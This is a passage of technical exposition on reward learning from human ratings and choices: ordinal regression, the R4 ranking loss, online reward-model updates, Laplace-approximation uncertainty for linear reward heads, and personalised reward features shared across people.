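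One remedy is ordinal regression, which estimates the class boundaries along with the weights, so the spacing of the classes comes from the data. If the boundaries are b₁ < b₂ < … and the noise is logistic, the probability of a rating below k is F(b_k − wᵀφ). Each rater can also have separate boundaries, which allows for strict and lenient raters, but each must then supply enough ratings to estimate them.

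*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* drops the spacing altogether. Its method, called R4, learns from people's ratings of whole trajectories, or parts of them, in three steps:

1. Draw one trajectory from each rating class and add up its discounted predicted rewards.
2. Rank these totals with a smooth approximation to sorting. For totals of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the true ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the smooth ones might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.
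3. Minimise the mean squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

Ordinary ranks jump when two totals change places, so they have no useful gradient. Smooth ranks have a gradient that can adjust the reward model. The squared error now applies to positions in an order, so the distance between totals no longer matters.

The paper's main theorem is that a reward function minimises this loss if and only if it puts the rating classes in the right order. The theorem holds when the ratings contain no noise and the model can represent the true reward function. An earlier rating-based method, RbRL, can exclude the true reward function because it pushes every total in a class towards the middle of that class's range.

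The theorem guarantees that R4 does not rule out the true reward function, but many others may remain. For the robot's four rated trips, the order requires only that w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative. The true weights (2, −1) qualify, but so do (1, −5), which would make the robot refuse to carry a parcel across a single carpet. The order alone therefore does not determine how many carpets a parcel is worth, although it avoids the wrong weights that plain regression on the ratings gave. More trips would narrow the range, especially trips whose order depends on this trade-off.

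In simulations with noiseless ratings, R4 did better than RbRL on three control tasks. A second comparison, on six tasks in which simulated robots stand, walk or run, also included three methods based on choices. Agents trained with R4 learned significantly faster than all the others on three of these six tasks and reached higher final returns on four.

Eight people then took part in a user study. Each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two tasks, reaching for a target with a simulated arm and making a one-legged robot hop. Participants chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one trajectory in a class, and people often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar scores under the task's own reward. Agents trained on these ratings with R4 still learned faster and earned higher returns than those trained with RbRL. Participants rated their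 workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The study had only eight participants, and it measured success by the task's built-in reward, which may not have matched what the participants wanted. These comparisons also did not include plain squared error on the ratings, so they don't show how much treating the ratings as numbers would have hurt the results.

### Updating the reward model during training

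The usual procedure collects all the choices before training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead update the reward model after every batch of 64 choices. The language model then learns from the revised rewards and generates the next batch of responses. The head's weights follow the logistic update given above, summed over the batch and passed through a standard optimiser, and the features change at the same time. The choices are therefore between responses from the current language model, where reward errors would do the most harm.

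Asghari and colleagues used a linear head for this method and found that replacing it with a small neural network brought no improvement. Their best version, however, uses a set of small networks, because disagreement between their scores shows where the reward is uncertain, and it selects responses for comparison on that basis. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the usual procedure with 200,000. They also predict, by extrapolation, a thousandfold saving at a million choices.

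A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula in place of human annotators. The simulated choices therefore fit the learner's noise model exactly, and the scoring criteria never changed, so the saving may be smaller with real annotators.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

A linear head offers a cheaper measure of uncertainty than a set of networks. *RewardUQ* describes the common approach, which starts with a Gaussian prior on the weights, with variance 1/λ for each. After fitting, it approximates the posterior by another Gaussian whose covariance is H⁻¹, where

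H = Σ p(1 − p)(φ_chosen − φ_rejected)(φ_chosen − φ_rejected)ᵀ + λI.

This is called a *Laplace approximation*. The standard error of a response's reward is √(φᵀH⁻¹φ). Recursive least squares gives the same expression, except that here H weights each comparison by p(1 − p), so close choices have more influence.

The factor p(1 − p) depends on the current weights, so each update of w would require a new sum over all past choices. Some researchers leave it out so they can update H one choice at a time. But the factor is never more than 1/4, so omitting it overweights the data by a factor of at least four. With plenty of data, the standard errors are at most half as large as they should be. A single scaling factor can correct the overall level, but it cannot restore the difference in weight between close choices and obvious ones.

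Choices don't determine the constant here either, so reward models trained on the same choices can each end up with a different one. Their scores for a response will then differ even if they agree on every comparison. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps the scores of its small-network heads centred on zero.

Its experiments compared four ways of measuring uncertainty, using networks with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The linear head did best in most settings, although a set of small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The methods that kept the network frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model than when it was a general language model. This is expected, since H describes uncertainty about the weights but not the features. If the hidden vector does not represent some property that people care about, the standard error can be small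 even though the reward is wrong.

The standard errors have two main uses. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies them to a head with about 512 parameters and uses the result to decide which pairs to show people. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) asks how easily an error in the weights could mislead training. Many training methods score several responses to a prompt and reinforce those that are better than average. The advantage of response j is

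A_j = wᵀ(φ_j − φ̄),

where φ̄ is the average feature vector. If its sign is wrong, training pushes the language model in the wrong direction. The smallest change in w that can reverse the sign has length |A_j|/‖φ_j − φ̄‖. Alternatively, the posterior gives A_j a standard error, and from this follows the probability that the sign is wrong.

The delivery robot can stay put or take one parcel across two carpets. With the weights estimated from its four noisy trips, (2.07, −1.07), the trip has an advantage of −0.033 over the average of the two options. The standard error is 0.134, so there is a 40% chance that the true advantage is positive. (The trip is actually worth exactly zero.) A cautious learner would ignore this comparison until it had more data.

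### One set of features, many people

All the reward models so far give everyone the same weights. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out what this means when 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A single reward function can serve the majority every time, or give each answer its share and leave everyone dissatisfied about half the time. They propose that person h has the reward

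r_h(x, y) = w_hᵀφ(x, y),

with features φ that everyone shares. The features and the training raters' weights are learned together from choices labelled with the rater's identity. For a new person, the features stay fixed and only w_h has to be estimated, by logistic regression.

Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model was not given these properties and had to learn its own features. With 32 features and ten choices from each new person, it predicted about 70% of that person's other choices.

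Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model did no better than leaving it unchanged, because the model was trained on the pooled choices of all raters. If half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, length has no average effect on their choices, so training does not lead the network to represent it. The last layer then has no length feature to reweight. The two-door example failed similarly, because opposite effects averaged to zero.

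Their theory also implies that it is better to have many raters than many choices from each. With a fixed number of raters, the error bound stays above zero even if each rater makes infinitely many choices. For a given total number of choices, the bound is smallest when each choice comes from a separately drawn rater.

Bose and colleagues keep the language model frozen and learn a matrix that maps its 4,096 features to a few basis rewards. Each person's weights on these rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. The table compares the method's prediction accuracy for new people with that of a single reward model fitted to the same features.

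| Data | Choices per new person | Single model | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Paid annotators comparing summaries | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Participants from 75 countries talking to chatbots | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated people chose according to weighted sums of ten existing reward models, so the linear assumption was true by design. The other two rows are better evidence because they use real people's choices. With 150 training choices per annotator instead of 100, the advantage on summaries shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4.

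Other versions differ mainly in where the features come from. *FaST* (2025) uses a separate frozen reward model for each feature and learns a person's weights from a short questionnaire. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) gives a theory of shared features that assumes each person's true reward is exactly a weighted sum of them.

The method can predict a person's choices well without recovering their weights. Ten choices cannot determine 32 weights, so the estimate depends partly on the penalty or the starting point, as it did when the robot's parcels and carpets always occurred together. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, reduce this problem by choosing which questions to ask. After each answer, they look for the pair of responses for which the predicted choice is least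 certain, which is the pair whose feature difference v has the largest vᵀH⁻¹v. They report that 10 to 20 questions are enough. In a test, real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time.

Even unlimited answers would not remove the ambiguity described above for trained networks, where an invertible matrix can change the features and weights without changing any prediction. Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on the squared length of the users' weight vectors, which keeps the weights from becoming extreme and makes training more stable. But a rotation leaves those lengths unchanged, so the penalty cannot select one set of axes. Two training runs could therefore predict the same choices for a person and still assign that person completely different weights.
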